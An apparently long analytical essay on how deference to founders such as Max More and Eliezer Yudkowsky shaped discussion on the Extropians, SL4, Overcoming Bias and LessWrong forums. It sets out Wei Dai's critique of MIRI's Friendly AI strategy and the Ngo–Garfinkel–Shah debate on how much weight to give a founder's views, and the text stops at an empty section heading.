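# How deference to founders shaped early AI safety mailing list discourse

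## The forums, their founders and what the archives can show

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of its early thinking took shape on three internet forums: the Extropians mailing list (started in 1991), the SL4 mailing list (2000) and the group blog Overcoming Bias (2006). People there argued about whether a machine could make itself far more intelligent than any human, how quickly that might happen, and whether such a machine would be dangerous by default. Researchers still use some of the terms and hold some of the positions from those arguments.

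A handful of people started the forums, and some of them also supplied the ideas that everyone else discussed. How far did the others accept those ideas because the reasons were good, and how far because of who gave them? The answer affects both who deserves credit and how much the agreement counts as evidence. If a hundred people each check an argument and find it sound, their agreement is decent evidence for it, but it adds very little if ninety-nine of them took the argument from the hundredth, because they then share that person's mistakes (a correlated error).

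### The Extropians list

Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including death, and many of them were libertarians. Their chief organiser was Max More, a philosopher who edited the magazine *Extropy*. He and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. The community was then growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*, an account of the movement's early years. The mailing list followed in 1991, according to *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997). Around the list's fifth anniversary, the cryptographer Hal Finney recalled in a message to it, *Re: The Extropian Principles* (Finney, 1996), that he had joined in August 1991.

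For its first years the list was private. Subscribers were institute members or paid a fee, and they mostly knew each other off the list, as Greg Burch, a lawyer and director of the institute, recalled. His *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (Burch, 1998) is the source for much of what follows on the rules. Around 1995 the institute dropped the fee and moved the list to standard software, and strangers began to arrive. By 1997 anyone could join with a one-line email.

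Traffic on the Extropians list varied widely. Tim May, once a very active poster, wrote in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996) that for most of 1993 it had more posts than Cypherpunks, a busy list for people interested in cryptography and privacy. The managers tried ratings for posters and quotas on posts, but May thought both were worse than the problem they were meant to solve. By early 1994, May and Perry Metzger, another prominent member, had left. An automatic tally from that spring, which Wilson (1994) forwarded to the Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, shows 24 messages from 21 people in a week.

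David McFadzean, who managed the list, sent new subscribers a welcome message signed with his own name and More's. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, McFadzean (1996) reposted a version stating that the list was not "a forum for debating the basics". Anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect to be refuted and then ignored. The list administrator judged personal quarrels, and a separate adjudicator heard appeals.

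Two years later, More (1998) loosened this in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, announcing that the main list would admit everyone, "anti-Extropian" included, and that the basics were now open to debate. A second list, for institute members only, would take the shared values as given. Burch's rules followed in August and made the institute the "owner" of the list, with the right to remove anyone at any time without notice. As a courtesy, the institute undertook to try a procedure first. A complainant had to identify the offending message and certify an honest attempt to settle the matter privately. The institute would then mediate, and the loser could appeal to a panel of members who held no office.

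On paper the owners could do almost anything, but in practice they did little. In *List Rules Part 1*, Russell (2001) replied as the institute's operations officer to a member who thought enforcement "all but non-existent". Russell described the policy as hands off except in extreme cases and gave one example, a 1999 moratorium on arguing about guns. Decisions of that kind went to More and the board. By 2002 the list also had a posting limit, which Lee Daniel Crocker defended as a crude check on quality in an exchange with Dossy (2002), in *Re: META: List Overposting*. Many members had reputations of their own, and some of them argued at length in 1998 about the Singularity, the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence.

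### SL4 and its forerunner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was nineteen and a regular on the Extropians mailing list when he announced a new list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called Extropians the new list's parent and relayed standing complaints that the older list had too little talk about what to do now, too few people with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts.

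Yudkowsky's remedy was to approve every subscriber personally and remove those who could not spell, reason or keep to the topic. The charter excluded ethics, philosophy and the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle. After a response to an opinion piece and a reply from its author, the exchange had to stop. Anyone who wanted to continue could take the matter to Extropians, or wait a week and write a counter-article of equal quality. The charter did allow some error correction. Members could object to logical and factual errors under a special subject tag, and Yudkowsky encouraged bystanders to declare who was right.

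SL4 came next. The initials stand for Shock Level Four, the top level of Yudkowsky's scale for how startling an idea about the future is. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. The day before, Assange (2000), later famous for WikiLeaks, had asked the Extropians whether a moderated version of their own list existed, which suggests there was demand for one. In July 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its central project became Friendly AI, his term for advanced AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky now ran the list and was also the leading theorist of the research programme that its members discussed.

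Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. It was moderated and preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. The old Extropian welcome message had taken much the same line, but there the basics were longevity and small government. Deciding what counts as basic has much more influence on how AI researchers will think when the list is about AI. Richard Loosemore, a critic of Yudkowsky, was banned from SL4 in 2006.

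Nobody seems to have published a subscriber count for SL4, but its own web page said that a dozen or more people were in its chat room at any hour. Relations between its founder, Yudkowsky, and its members could be strained. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* says that he often voiced frustration that the people he argued with could not think in ways he considered obviously rational, tried to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence), and then largely withdrew to do research. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a long-time member's memoir, gives a similar account from the members' side and says that one exchange went so badly that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to the theorem afterwards.

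### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Robin Hanson, an economist and another veteran of the Extropian years, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006. It was a blog, so listed contributors wrote the posts and readers replied in comments. Rice found twenty-one contributors listed in an early snapshot of the site. They included Finney, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Several others were academics with no stake in Yudkowsky's programme. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts that drew readers. In late 2008 the two argued on the blog about "foom", or hard takeoff, in which one AI system rises very quickly to superhuman ability by improving itself. Their book of the debate also contains guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman.

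Yudkowsky then used his posts from Overcoming Bias as the initial content for a new site, LessWrong. He seems to have shared some control over the move, since he reported in February 2009 that he, Hanson and Bostrom were still revising the plans for how the two sites would relate. Only administrators could post until general posting opened on 5 March 2009. By 2011 SL4 was nearly inactive, and LessWrong had roughly a thousand times its traffic.

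Many members moved through the whole series of forums. *My Recollection* describes its writer's path from Extropians to SL4, then to SL4's chat room, and on to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, took a different route. He started the everything-list in January 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible worlds exist, and later told its members that many people from the Singularity Institute had been following it for years. In the same message, *everything-list and the Singularity*, he said that he spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong and that Bostrom's institute sponsored it. Dai has since become a critic from within. In *Wei Dai's Shortform* he lists Yudkowsky's "founder effects" (the lasting influence of a group's first members) that he thinks still damage the field, and says he argued against one of them from the beginning.

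The overlap affects how the record should be read, because a newcomer to LessWrong in 2009 met people who had been arguing with each other for ten years or more and had already decided, at least to their own satisfaction, which questions were open.

### Deference, persuasion and two kinds of power

In this report, a founder is someone who started a forum or the research programme that people discussed on it. More started a forum, and Yudkowsky started both SL4 and the research programme discussed there.

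Founders can hold two sorts of power. Owner power is control over who may post on a forum and which discussions may continue. Idea authority is the power of a person's proposals to set what a group discusses, in which words, and what counts as the default answer. Somebody can have either without the other. More and his board could expel any Extropian they liked, but they couldn't use that power to make members care about a topic. A member with no office could set the topic for a month by writing something interesting. Yudkowsky saw the difference in 1999, when he disclaimed any authority over other Singularitarians in the Singularitarian charter and called his concept of the list "only one opinion". He added that it was the opinion presently in the charter, and that people should be sure they knew what they were doing before they departed from it.

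Dissent means public disagreement, with reasons, on a matter the group treats as important. Insults don't count, and quibbles about arithmetic count only if a conclusion the group cares about depends on the arithmetic.

Deference is the hard one. It means giving a belief more weight because a certain person holds it, beyond the reasons that person gives. Take a claim H, the reasons R that a founder offers for it, and the fact F that the founder believes it. Then a reader's deference is the gap between two probabilities:

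P(H | R and F) − P(H | R)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous by default. An unsigned essay with good arguments would raise that estimate to 50%, and the same essay with Yudkowsky's name on it would raise it to 70%. The 30-point increase from the arguments is persuasion, and the further 20 points from the name are deference. Deference defined this way is not necessarily a mistake, since a person's record of being right gives others some reason to expect that person to be right again.

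In real cases, persuasion and deference occur together. Someone can be argued into a belief and still rely on the person who argued for it to decide what to think about next. *My Recollection* recounts that Yudkowsky called AI dangerous by default, "made lots of arguments", and eventually convinced the writer, while others remain unconvinced. The writer also slowly accepted Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for Bayes' theorem, but only after some study of information theory and thermodynamics. Both look like persuasion. But the writer also says that the community "stopped depending on the founder" in later years, when people drifted off to local meetups.

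The formula also treats the reasons as fixed, but people read a founder's long essay to the end and skim a stranger's. A reader who opens only the founder's essay, but would judge the stranger's just as fairly, has a deference of zero by the formula. Because of idea authority, that reader's opinions will still follow the founder's.

### Signs of deference in an archive

Nobody reading old email can rerun history with the names removed. Some events come close to doing it, though.

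One sign of deference is a shift of opinion after a founder announces a view and gives no new argument for it. To find such a shift, a reader needs dated evidence of what members wrote before and after the announcement, and of anything else that arrived in between. The shift is easy to misread because the argument may have reached members another way, such as through a web page they had all read. The evidence for deference is much stronger when those who changed their minds cite the founder's view itself as their reason.

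Members may also come to believe something because of an argument, concede when a critic shows that the argument fails, and still hold the belief by default a year later. They may have had other support for it, but then somebody should have been able to say what that support was, and one can check whether anybody did. The concession is essential because, if the group never accepted the refutation, the surviving belief is just part of an ongoing disagreement, and the critic may have been wrong.

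The last sign is that similar criticisms are treated differently depending on who makes them. The best evidence would be a case where two people raise nearly the same objection, one with standing and one without, and the founder writes pages in reply to the first and brushes off the second. Such differences have many innocent explanations. The fifth person to raise a point will get a shorter answer than the first did, and a rude critic may get none. A group that listens to professors and ignores amateurs is also deferring to credentials rather than to its founder, which could even work against a founder who has none.

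### What survives and what is missing

About 130,000 Extropians messages are publicly available, written by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The successor list brings the total to about 256,000 over two decades, although around a year and a half of messages is missing between the two archives. A copy of SL4's messages also survives on Dai's website. The format is useful here because messages carry a sender and a date, and often the text they answer. For example, Greg A's reply (2000) in a thread about a *Washington Post* article includes the whole article below it.

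The public archive did not cover the list's earliest years. Yudkowsky learned this in June 1999 from another member, who also told him that the list had once forbidden subscribers to copy messages to outsiders. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, concluded that five years of posts were gone and compared the loss, in capitals, to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied the same day, "Eliezer, relax!" He said he had practically all the messages since 1991 or 1992, and believed that at least a couple of others did too. Finney had mentioned archives of his own three years earlier. So the messages from the period when More and his friends were forming the list's habits still existed in 1999, in private hands.

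Other conversations never entered either list's archive. Members talked for hours in the SL4 chat room, which was friendlier to newcomers than the list and so a likely place for people to form their first opinions. They also wrote to each other privately. Burch's procedure required a complainant to try private mail first, so the public record of a quarrel may be missing its beginning.

McFadzean's 1996 welcome message asked subscribers not to post "me-too" messages, which was sensible for people who paid for their bandwidth. But a "me-too" is deference in written form, since it agrees with a named person without giving a reason. If members obeyed the rule, the archive understates how much they deferred. The discouragement of arguments about the basics has the opposite effect, because it reduces the dissent on record. When nobody in a thread objects to a founder's premise, members may have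 checked it and agreed, or they may have kept quiet because they knew such objections were unwelcome.

The archives don't record people who read without posting, and people who left the lists mostly didn't explain why. May said only that he and Metzger had their own reasons for leaving. Later recollections fill some of these gaps, but they are less reliable than dated messages. LessWrong's history dates the creation of SL4 to around 2001, although people were already posting to the list in early 2000. Yudkowsky, himself a regular on the Extropians list, mistakenly believed that it began in 1996.

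No published study appears to have measured who replied to whom on these forums, or how often members changed their positions after a founder spoke. The tally that Wilson forwarded in 1994 suggests that a simple count would settle little. More, a founder, has the largest share of that week's text, at 18.3%, but all of it came from one long email, so the figure doesn't show that he dominated the list. The tally lists 24 messages from 21 people, and three other posters sent two each, which leaves only one for More.

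The evidence therefore consists of individual cases, which can show that something happened but not how often. These cases also skew towards conflict, because quarrels produce many messages, while a member who quietly adopted the founder's view, for good reasons or bad, may never have written anything.

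## The view that deference to founders misdirected the field

Wei Dai thinks that people in AI safety deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy, and that they could have seen at the time that the strategy was bad. He argued with Yudkowsky for years and shares most of his assumptions about the danger of AI, so his criticism does not come from an outsider's ignorance.

He made it in November 2025, in comments under *The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025), whose author had called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AI. Dai found this strange, given five mistakes that he attributed to Yudkowsky:

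1. He aimed for a "technological victory", in which his own side would build the decisive AI, and worried too little that this would inspire others to try the same.
2. He thought a small team could win that race while also carrying the extra burden of making its AI safe.
3. He expected progress to come quickly relative to the difficulty of the problems, even the narrow ones he worked on himself. One of these was decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, which Dai says remains far from solved some sixteen years later.
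4. He wrote in a highly confident style and did not push back when people deferred to him too much.
5. He still dwells on one danger, takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, and neglects many others.

"These seemed like obvious mistakes even at the time", Dai added, and said that he had written posts and comments arguing against them.

He soon expanded the charge in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), which concerns MIRI's plan, as of about 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI. Dai argues that the plan was bad even if the technical problem had been easy, in answer to the usual excuse that nobody could have known how hard it would be. He argues that MIRI would have built its own metaethics (its theory of what moral claims mean and what makes them true) into the machine, against the views of many philosophers. A small team could never have justified enough confidence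 to switch the machine on, so it would have had to either stop short and waste the effort or go ahead recklessly. Success would have given a few people enormous power without the consent of the public, which would have refused. He also argues that the attempt predictably drew others into the race and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to be heard.

Dai doesn't set his case out in formal steps, but it needs these four:

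1. Yudkowsky held these strategic views.
2. Other people adopted them largely because he did.
3. Good objections were available at the time.
4. Money, people and attention followed the views.

This view depends on whether the ignored objections were good. Ignoring a mistaken objection does no harm, and a plan with serious flaws may still be better than the alternatives.

### What Yudkowsky planned

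People remember MIRI's plan differently, so this premise needs dated quotations from Yudkowsky. Dai first wrote that MIRI intended its AI to take over the world. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and understood them to be working on the technical problem, building a public field around it and trying to improve the judgement of key decision-makers. Dai then softened the wording of the claim.

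Older documents support Dai on the main point. In its newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the Singularity Institute told SL4 readers that Yudkowsky's theory of Friendly AI had to be complete enough before its AI project could responsibly begin. In February 2011 it told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it was laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI. A commenter in the *Relitigating* thread also found a video, first hosted in 2011, in which Yudkowsky explained why the institute existed: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

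It is less clear how sure Yudkowsky was. In a 2008 paper he argued for working on Friendly AI before trying to enhance human intelligence. But he also wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was the easier or safer route, and that he might switch jobs if a better one appeared. Habryka thinks this shows a lot of doubt, contrary to the charge that Yudkowsky had too little. Dai looks instead at Yudkowsky's philosophy, noting that he used to say he had "solved metaethics". Both may be right, because a person can be modest about which project to choose and still be far too confident about the parts that go into it.

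### Whether others followed because of him

The evidence is thinnest for the premise that people deferred to Yudkowsky. Supporting it requires examples of people who changed their minds when he spoke, or who name him as their reason. Benson-Tilsen does name him. When people asked in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, Benson-Tilsen now wishes he had said it was mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. This is a clear admission of deference, but it comes from one person, nine years later.

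Dai's best example is intelligence amplification, the idea of first making people smarter, for instance by selecting embryos, and then leaving AI to them. In 2011 Justin Shovelain, another member of the community, circulated a document arguing for this order. Shovelain told Dai that most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed or nearly agreed. The idea then faded. Dai says it would be "rather surprising" if Yudkowsky's insistence on building Friendly AI directly had nothing to do with its fading, but he also says he has no direct evidence.

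Other participants in the *Relitigating* thread had different explanations. One thought that anything resembling eugenics puts people off. Another recalled several conversations where people assumed that MIRI was already working on amplification. This commenter had presumably read Yudkowsky's 2008 paper, but didn't remember the passage against amplification and had believed that Yudkowsky favoured it. Readers who never noticed that Yudkowsky had rejected amplification can't have been deferring to him when they neglected it.

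The 2011 discussion also complicates Dai's case. In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (Dai, 2011), he said he was surprised that so few people were arguing for AI first, which was Yudkowsky's order. If Shovelain's readers mostly preferred the opposite order, they were not deferring to Yudkowsky in the strict sense, because their beliefs had not moved towards his. Yet the work continued in his direction. Idea authority explains this better, because a founder's plan can remain the default even among people who would choose another if asked.

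Some people disagreed openly with Yudkowsky. Asked *What are your most important disagreements with other FHI/SIAI people?*, a researcher at Bostrom's institute said that Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time and that he expected more from other approaches. He added that his colleagues doubted that a hard takeoff was inevitable. They gave each step towards disaster a probability between 20% and 80%, and he recalled that these multiplied to around 10–20%. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, favoured technical research as Yudkowsky did, but told the funder Holden Karnofsky in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that he probably had a wider spread of reasons than Yudkowsky. One was that academics responded much better to technical work than to strategy.

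Dai and Benson-Tilsen disagree about whether the people who deferred could have done otherwise. Dai says that anyone planning a career in the field could have become an expert on these questions first. Benson-Tilsen answers that each question would take a career in itself, and that he was "just a kid" when he started. Dai replies that Yudkowsky was young too and had to begin from nothing, while everyone after him could build on what he had written. Dai also thinks Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions, and that people wrongly took this as a reason to trust his choice of strategy. Benson-Tilsen thinks that being good at explaining the background is strong evidence of being good at choosing a strategy. If Dai is right, deference was avoidable, but that doesn't establish how common it was.

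### What Dai said at the time

Dai's claim that the errors were visible is much easier to check, because he left a written record. He dates his opposition to 2004 and quotes a message in which he suggested that the Singularity Institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring other routes, such as intelligence amplification. In the lines he quotes, he proposes a different plan but doesn't mention rivals or the weakness of small teams.

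Those objections appear in Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). Dai thought the chance of building a Friendly AI was low, even with unlimited money, and the risk of building or helping to build an unfriendly one was high. He reasoned that building a Friendly AI must require some minimum level of intelligence. Since humans seem barely clever enough to build an unfriendly AI, which is easier, it would be a surprising coincidence if they were also clever enough to build a Friendly one. One commenter objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as raw intelligence, so a species clever enough to build windmills might eventually build space shuttles. Dai answered that only the next hundred years or so mattered, since enhanced or uploaded humans would probably take over the problem after that.

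In the same comments he listed the downsides of even trying. Many people are competitive, so an attempt gives them another motive to build AI of their own. Ideas and code leak unless security is nearly perfect. The team may build an unfriendly AI by accident. And it is hard to campaign for delaying AI while building one. These points match the first two errors on the 2025 list almost exactly, and he made them four years before OpenAI was founded, though a year after DeepMind was. Someone, apparently Dai, also raised the worry with the institute in a thread titled *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, asking how talented a team had to be before its attempt did more good than harm. He named an arms race among the harms.

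The complaint about dwelling on one risk dates from April 2012, when *against "AI risk"* (Dai, 2012) asked why the institute and LessWrong worried so much about a sudden AI disaster and so little about engineered diseases, war, or bad philosophies that might override human values. Carl Shulman gave a substantive reply based on his own research into the alternatives. He thought biological risk, for instance, was less likely to end humanity and far less neglected, and he said several items on Dai's list were forms of AI risk anyway. But when Dai asked whether a newcomer reading the institute's material would conclude that it cared about a narrow range of scenarios, the reply was "Yes."

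Dai made his most detailed criticism in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (Dai, 2013). Shulman had argued that a small team could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai pointed to the history of philosophy, in which almost no major problem has a solution that philosophers accept as final. The design of a Friendly AI would contain many philosophical assumptions, some of them permanent once the machine was running, and Dai asked how any team could know that it had them right. Yudkowsky replied that the real answers to such problems should be short once people cleared up their confusions, and that the philosophers who had failed worked nothing like him. Dai told him he feared that "you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly."

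The remaining two errors are less well documented. In 2013, Dai said that Yudkowsky was overconfident about metaethics, utilitarianism and personal identity, and that their shared approach to decision theory still had unresolved paradoxes. But these complaints were about Yudkowsky's confidence, and in them Dai did not predict how slowly decision theory would progress or warn that readers were deferring too much.

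Another critic, Bill Hibbard, had already argued in his 2003 *SIAI critique* that only a public movement and government regulation could make powerful organisations build safe AI. Dai's complaint was that MIRI seldom answered, not that anyone had silenced him, as Loosemore claimed after being banned from SL4. Muehlhauser explained in 2013 that replying to critics takes enormous amounts of time, citing Bostrom, who had needed about two and a half years to write up perhaps a tenth of the basics. Dai called this a "generic excuse", reasonable to give critics who knew little but not one who accepted most of MIRI's premises. After Yudkowsky joined the thread, Dai said he was satisfied with MIRI's level of engagement, and Muehlhauser later answered two of Dai's older posts.

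People did raise objections, and some got answers, but it is harder to say whether the objections were strong enough to defeat the plan. Paul Christiano, who was affiliated with MIRI but disagreed with Yudkowsky on many of these points, argued in 2013 that Dai had not shown why a team must solve deep philosophical problems first. Christiano said the team could aim for machines that left people in control and able to go on thinking. Dai replied that "in control" was itself hard to define, and that less careful developers would not wait.

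In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took the other side for the sake of argument, though he said he believed about three-quarters of it. He accepted that the plan had terrible flaws but argued that this didn't settle the question, because every alternative had them too. A large international project, he argued, would also have to rely on disputed philosophy and would miss hidden problems. He thought amplification would probably bring the same outcome sooner, because existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. Dai had argued in 2011 that cleverer people would see the danger more clearly, but Byrnes saw little connection between cleverness and seeing the danger among the clever people around him.

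Habryka took a middle position. After rereading the old threads, he agreed that there had been a real debate, that amplification now looks like the much better bet, and that Dai deserves credit for saying so early. But he also thought Shulman had been proved right, since MIRI saw that its research wasn't going to work and stopped. Dai draws a darker lesson from the same fact. He thinks the world was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell so far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world. Nobody can test that, but it is an answer to Habryka, because MIRI's decision to stop when its research was obviously failing doesn't show that it would have stopped if the flaws had been subtle.

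### Where the money and attention went

At first, the field had very little money to misdirect. In 2004, according to the Singularity Institute, all donations went towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. In 2011, the institute still described a project of several million dollars a year as something for the future.

Donors also had few other places to send money. A defender of MIRI, apparently Yudkowsky, made this point in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, where he based the organisation's chances on the grounds that nobody else seemed to be doing the work or to care enough to start. The donor Jaan Tallinn told GiveWell (2011) that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. Donors in that position could back Yudkowsky's programme without deferring to him. However, Dai's 2004 message partly answers this argument, because Dai asked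 the existing institute to spend its resources differently, which did not require a second organisation.

Not all of the institute's resources went into building an AI. Muehlhauser told Open Philanthropy that for most of its history it had been busy with strategic research, community-building and rationality training. Attention may be a better measure than resources. In a later comment, Dai estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion as Christiano's. He concluded that Christiano's approach might look more promising only because fewer people had criticised it.

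The most serious charge is that the plan to build Friendly AI created rivals. According to an article Dai cites, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of human-level AI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, then co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes objects that Yudkowsky could have given the talk and made the introduction without planning to build Friendly AI. In 2000, Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI was dangerous. Byrnes also guesses that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to build nothing powerful, and so had no reason to race it. If publicity sped up AI development, Dai's own 2004 advice to put more resources into highlighting the dangers might have done so too.

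MIRI has since moved towards that advice. Recent donations have paid for a technical governance team and a book with a publicity campaign, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), whereas earlier ones paid for alignment research. Dai thinks MIRI changed course mainly because the technical problem turned out to be hard, not because his arguments won. MIRI and its supporters had spent years disputing those arguments, so in his view people on LessWrong never came to take them for granted, and few people now think to use them against the companies still in the race.

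## The view that founders earned their influence by argument

Wei Dai's case depends on Yudkowsky having had more influence than his ideas deserved. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 that most people who defer carefully should give Yudkowsky more weight than they do. He was commenting on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), which advised readers not to defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

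Ngo conceded that some people rely on Yudkowsky too much, and that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thinks very few people produce important new ideas, and that most readers underestimate how rare such people are because an argument looks obvious once somebody has made it. Anyone who works on new questions will also get some things wrong, so he considers a mixed record unavoidable. He thinks people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made a big claim, largely for lack of the early insights. Ngo would therefore defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, while discounting his confidence.

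He offered two pieces of evidence. The first was that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was right, because they may have moved out of deference to him. The second, stronger piece was that Paul Christiano had just published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, and the agreements were substantial. Simple deference is unlikely to explain them, because Christiano had been arguing with Yudkowsky in public for years. Deference is also unlikely to explain why Holden Karnofsky came to share much of the worry about AI, since he had earlier dismissed it publicly.

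Garfinkel replied that being innovative and being a reliable judge are different things. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory, when others dismissed it, is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers get attached to their theories, and some are early only because they are more confident than the evidence justifies.

### An overconfident source of good ideas

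Ngo and Garfinkel can both be right, as a small invented example shows. Suppose an innovator proposes ten ideas that nobody else has thought of, calls each one 90% likely to be true, and turns out to be right about three. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The innovator's score is:

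(3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.57

The innovator's probabilities score worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. A careful colleague who gave each idea 30% would score 0.21.

Suppose that investigating an idea takes 1 unit of effort and that a true idea is worth 20. Investigating all ten takes 10 units and yields 60. The careful colleague had no ideas to contribute, so without the innovator there would have been nothing to score or investigate. The overconfidence does no damage here either. A reader who knows that the innovator's 90% really means 30% still investigates everything, because 30% of 20 is 6, well above the 1 unit of effort each idea takes.

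Believing the 90% figure starts to do damage when acting on an idea takes a lot of resources. If each idea takes 10 units, a reader who believes the figure expects a return of 18 per idea, backs all ten, and uses 100 units to get 60. A reader who corrects the figure to 30% expects a return of 6 and backs none. Ngo's defence is therefore strong for small commitments, such as reading an argument or spending a few months on a research question. It is much weaker for large ones like staking an organisation on building a Friendly AI, which is the kind Dai was complaining about.

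### Deferring to a whole worldview

Ngo then developed a more general theory in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). People who want to take account of several experts usually average the experts' probabilities, one question at a time. Ngo argued that this merges their opinions too early.

His example is a student considering applying to MIT. One adviser thinks the student will very likely get in and very likely regret going. Another thinks the student has almost no chance but would love it there. Suppose the first adviser gives a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy there if admitted, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Both advisers then put the chance of getting in and being happy at 9%, so both would tell the student not to put much effort into applying. Averaging their answers to each question separately gives 50% and 50%, which makes the combined chance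 25%, nearly three times what either adviser believes.

Ngo would instead ask each adviser for a complete plan and combine the plans, for instance by giving each adviser a share of the budget. The shares would depend on how useful their past advice has been, and advisers would have the most say over the decisions that matter most to them. A record of predictions is only a rough guide to how useful someone's advice is, because a person who rejects every extreme claim will nearly always be right but may miss the one that mattered. Ngo admits that advice is harder to judge than predictions, since people follow only a little of the advice they get and never learn how the rest would have turned out.

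Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought Ngo was underrating the importance of the probabilities. Shah had heard, second-hand, that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. If that was right, work to stop a pandemic from ending humanity matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI does not cause doom. Shah put the risk below 50%, so in his view AI removes less than half of the value of that work. A donor choosing between the two causes would value pandemic work more than 5,000 times as highly using Shah's estimate as using the one attributed to Yudkowsky.

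Ngo answered that nobody was proposing to take Yudkowsky's numbers literally. Suppose the value of some project depends on whether Yudkowsky's key claims are correct, and Yudkowsky says 90% while everyone else says 10%. A sensible reader might halve Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and give the result 30% of the total weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2

That is only about twice what the reader would have believed without him. Shah called this "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses", because two actions can differ enormously in value even when people disagree only slightly about who is right. He agreed that it was reasonable to divide resources among advisers, but pointed out that the shares would then matter a lot. Cutting someone's share from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

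Ngo first gave Yudkowsky's worldview 10%, then raised the figure to 15 or 20% after thinking about it further. That is a lot for one person, given that Ngo gives a typical critic less than 0.1%, but Dai's estimate of the online discussion suggests that Yudkowsky's programme got a far larger share. There were few other worldviews in the early years, so Ngo's theory can justify Yudkowsky's large share of attention in 2005 much more easily than the same share ten years later.

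### What Yudkowsky wrote against conformity

In December 2007, Yudkowsky published a series of essays on Overcoming Bias about how groups stop thinking, which a founder who wanted followers seems unlikely to have done. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", he argued that any group with a goal it admires will drift towards hostility to outsiders and uncritical praise of its leaders unless its members keep working against the drift. He held that this happens even when the cause is good, because its members are still human.

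In *Cultish Countercultishness* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that his own causes, AI and rationality, were both at risk of becoming cultish. He said he often worried that Singularitarianism would become a cult, but he disliked being asked for reassurance that it wasn't one. He argued that groups don't divide neatly into cults and non-cults, and that people who relax after deciding theirs isn't a cult will stop watching for ordinary failures. He also saw that his position was awkward, since an evil guru would also write an elaborate essay explaining why his group was not a cult. He advised readers to look at how the group reasons and decide for themselves.

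Yudkowsky suspected that people who ask the question are mostly afraid of disagreeing alone. He was thinking of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line and the real subject often agreed with them. Subjects conformed far less when a single actor disagreed with the others. In a companion essay, Yudkowsky inferred that the first dissenter has by far the hardest job. He compared joining a known rebellion to wearing black to school, and dissenting alone to wearing a clown suit. He also warned against dissenting for its own sake, and said he had to correct for his own tendency to dissent too easily.

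These essays are decent evidence that Yudkowsky did not want unthinking agreement, and they gave his readers terms for objecting to it. But Dai complained that Yudkowsky didn't push back when people deferred to him on particular questions, and a general warning against hero worship does not address that complaint.

### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

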